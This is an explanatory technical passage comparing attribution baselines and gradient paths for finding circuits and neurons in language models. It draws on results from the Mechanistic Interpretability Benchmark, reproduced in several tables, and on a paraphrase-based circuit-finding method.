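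The main experiment set the highest-ranked neurons to zero and measured the decline in quality of the top ten search results. Zeroing the top 0.1 percent of neurons for "non-relevant" reduced quality by 43 percent on MS MARCO, the dataset the model was trained on, and by an average of 36 percent on five other datasets. Zeroing the top 0.1 percent for "relevant" reduced it by only 5 and 3 percent, respectively. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers changed it by less than 1 percent.

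The neurons credited for "non-relevant" evidently affect how search results are ranked. But the credits are calculated using activations on padding as the baseline, while the removal test sets neurons to zero. This mismatch could explain part of the contrast between the two lists.

### Counterfactual, mean and optimized baselines

The most systematic comparison of baselines and paths inside language models concerns circuits, which usually consist of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (*MIB*, 2025) set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. Its tasks are completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to ___" with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions from ARC, a dataset with an easy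 and a challenging part.

To evaluate a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it and measure $m$, a difference between the raw scores of two answers. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's difference. To avoid picking one circuit size, they let $C_k$ be the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections and define the circuit-model distance as

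$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

A distance of 0 is best. The estimate uses ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections. The measure gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits reproduce nothing at sizes up to 5 percent and everything from 10 percent on still has a distance of only about 0.07.

The simplest method they test is edge attribution patching. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

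$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v} .$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $a'_u$ is its replacement value, and $a_v$ is the input of $v$. The gradient is computed only on the original prompt, so the replacement value affects only the first factor. Since the method also has no path, it isolates the effect of the baseline.

Mueller and colleagues compare three kinds of replacement values. Counterfactual values come from an altered prompt, which in the task with names replaces the second mention of the giver with a new name, so neither of the first two people is the obvious recipient. Mean values are averages over the dataset. For optimized values, the researchers start from the mean and adjust it to harm the model's predictions as little as possible.

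| Task and model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimized | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual values do best in each row, by a wide margin in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues caution that this is expected, because the evaluation also replaces components outside the circuit with counterfactual values. The method and the test therefore compare the prompt with the same alternative.

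A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a small model to complete the sentences with names using a circuit they had specified in advance, then checked whether each method ranked the connections in that circuit above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. Mean values scored 0.78, optimized values 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. This is only one small model, but counterfactual values lost their advantage when the test did not use them. The large gap in GPT-2 is therefore stronger evidence for matching the baseline to the question than for using counterfactual baselines in general.

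### Interpolating inputs or activations

The benchmark also includes two versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over five steps. The version from Hanna and colleagues interpolates the input, and the other interpolates the activations of one layer at a time. Both use counterfactual values.

| Task and model | One gradient | Interpolated input | Interpolated activations |
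|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Interpolating the input and interpolating the activations give results within 0.03 of each other in nine of the eleven combinations of task and model. Interpolating the activations does much worse in the other two, the ARC tests with Llama, but better on the known circuit. Interpolating the input is usually the practical choice because it takes less compute.

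Averaging over a path helps a great deal with names in Qwen, but a single gradient does better in two of the Llama tests. Some of these differences may be noise. On a second, private set of ARC Easy questions, the single gradient's distance rose from 0.11 to 0.20, while the distances for the two interpolation methods stayed at about 0.10 and 0.30.

Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection separately did not solve the problem. This method scored 0.02 on names in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, and it scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, which is worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

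### The results for single neurons

The benchmark has separate results for neurons, which Mueller and colleagues define as single coordinates of any hidden vector, even one that doesn't directly follow a nonlinear function. These results compare a single gradient with an average over a path. Both methods use counterfactual replacement values, so the comparison is not evidence about the choice of baseline.

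| Task and model | One gradient | Average over a path | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Averaging reduced the distance in ten of the eleven combinations of task and model and doubled the score on the known circuit. The evidence for using a path instead of a single gradient is therefore more consistent for neurons than for connections. On ARC with Llama, however, both methods were only slightly better than a random circuit.

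Including a neuron in a circuit brings in its part of every connection that leaves its component, whether or not that connection is needed. Neuron circuits therefore use up their allowance quickly, which is how Mueller and colleagues explain these circuits' poor scores. For this reason, we can't conclude from the higher distances that neurons are worse building blocks than connections.

### Finding circuits without a counterfactual

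Counterfactual prompts take work to write, and different choices can produce different circuits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to do without them. They cite earlier findings that circuits found with one sentence template don't always carry over to paraphrases, and they use paraphrases to look for parts that do. Their units are attention heads and the two weight matrices of each feed-forward block, so GPT-2 Small has only 168 of them. The method has three steps:

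1. For each example of a task, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases, and average these gradients.
2. Within each layer, and separately for attention and feed-forward units, find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the gradients' squared size over all examples.
3. Score each unit by its share of those directions per weight, multiplied by how well the gradients of its group agree across examples.

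To measure the agreement, they scale each example's gradient to length 1 and take the length of the average. Two identical gradients give 1, two perpendicular ones give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0.

On twelve tasks in two small models, Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching and its variants. For the task with names in GPT-2, the ten highest-ranked heads were all among those earlier researchers had identified by hand. Comparing the directions between tasks, they found that attention heads in early layers do similar work for most tasks, while units in late layers serve narrower families of related tasks. If this holds for larger models, a high score for an early head is weak evidence that the head is specific to the task being studied.

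Because the method has no baseline or path, its scores don't add up to a change in output, and they don't show whether a unit raises or lowers the output. Saturation may also be a problem again, because the method takes gradients only at the actual prompts. An example the model already answers with near certainty has a very small loss gradient, so it hardly influences the directions found in the second step. The evaluation still depends on counterfactuals. To check the ranking, Zhang and colleagues replace the top units' activations with values from an altered prompt and measure how much the model's output changes.
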